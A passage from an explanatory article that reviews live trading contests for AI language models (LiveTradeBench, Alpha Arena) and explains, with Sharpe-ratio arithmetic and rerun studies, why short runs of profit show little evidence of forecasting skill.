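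This study's record is weaker than a public registration. Upadhyay froze the plan on 2 November 2026, opened the blind data two days later, kept the hashes only in local logs, and did not save earlier versions of the plan.

### Live trading contests

A live contest rules out memorised outcomes, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models trade.

| Contest | Length | Models | Market | Result |
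|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 21 | 15 US stocks, with news | All 21 gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 6 | Cryptocurrencies, no news | 2 gained, 4 lost |
| Alpha Arena, stock round | Four contests of two weeks | 8 | US technology stocks | 6 of 32 results profitable |

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran a contest from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models could hold shares or cash but not sell short, so they were likely to gain in a rising market whatever they chose. The S&P 500 rose roughly 5% between those dates, and the median model gained 3.6%.

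Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing, because delaying the models' decisions lowered their returns. For stocks, however, a two-day delay slightly raised the average return. If the models had been profiting from timely news, the delay should have lowered it.

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a trading contest for AI models, and gave each model 10,000 dollars. The first season began on 18 October 2025, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. It used only numerical market data, according to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, so it did not test forecasting from headlines. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances ranging from 4,126 dollars for GPT-5 to 12,231 dollars for Qwen3 Max.

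*Zero alpha* (2025) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by 27 October, halfway through the contest. In its simulations of random trading with similar borrowing and frequency, about 10% of the runs did as well as the best model. Qwen and DeepSeek had lost most of their gains by early November.

In the later stock round, the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Six of the 32 results were profitable, whereas random trading without costs would make a profit about half the time, which suggests that bad luck alone does not explain the results. Nof1's founder says the models mistime trades, misjudge position sizes and trade too often. Given the same prompt, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

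The same report cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Headlines about the winner are therefore weak evidence of skill, because the best of several unskilled traders will usually make a profit.

### Why weeks of profit prove little

Suppose a trader's skill gives an annual Sharpe ratio of $S$ after removing the market's movement. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a profit over $y$ years is $\Phi(S\sqrt{y})$.

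| Length of test | No skill | Sharpe ratio of 1 | Sharpe ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trading days | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| 50 trading days | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| 1 year | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 4 years | 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

If one model in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 2 and the other nine have no skill, a profit over two weeks raises the chance that a given model is skilled from 10% to only 13%. A profit over 50 days raises it to 15%.

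The best stock result in LiveTradeBench was GPT-4.1's annual Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 days, that corresponds to a t-statistic of

$$2.64 \times \sqrt{50/252} \approx 1.2$$

This result is not statistically significant, even before subtracting the market's gain or correcting for choosing the best of 21 models. A strategy with a true annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 would take nearly four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 1.96.

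Running the same model again would help, but a live contest can't repeat its dates. Wang reran models in historical simulations and found that two runs of one model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the gap between the best and worst of the six models was 8.7 points. A ranking based on one run per model would therefore partly reflect differences in random seeds.

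Wang also split each run's return into the part from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, and the remainder, called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is therefore more informative, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

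Scoring each decision makes better use of the data than comparing final balances. Across the 9,101 purchases and sales in Wang's runs, the average gain relative to the market over the next five days was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The six models were small or mid-sized, so a stronger one might do better. But two of the three test periods, 2020 and 2022, came before every model's training cutoff, and the models' stock choices did not beat the market even with that possible advantage.
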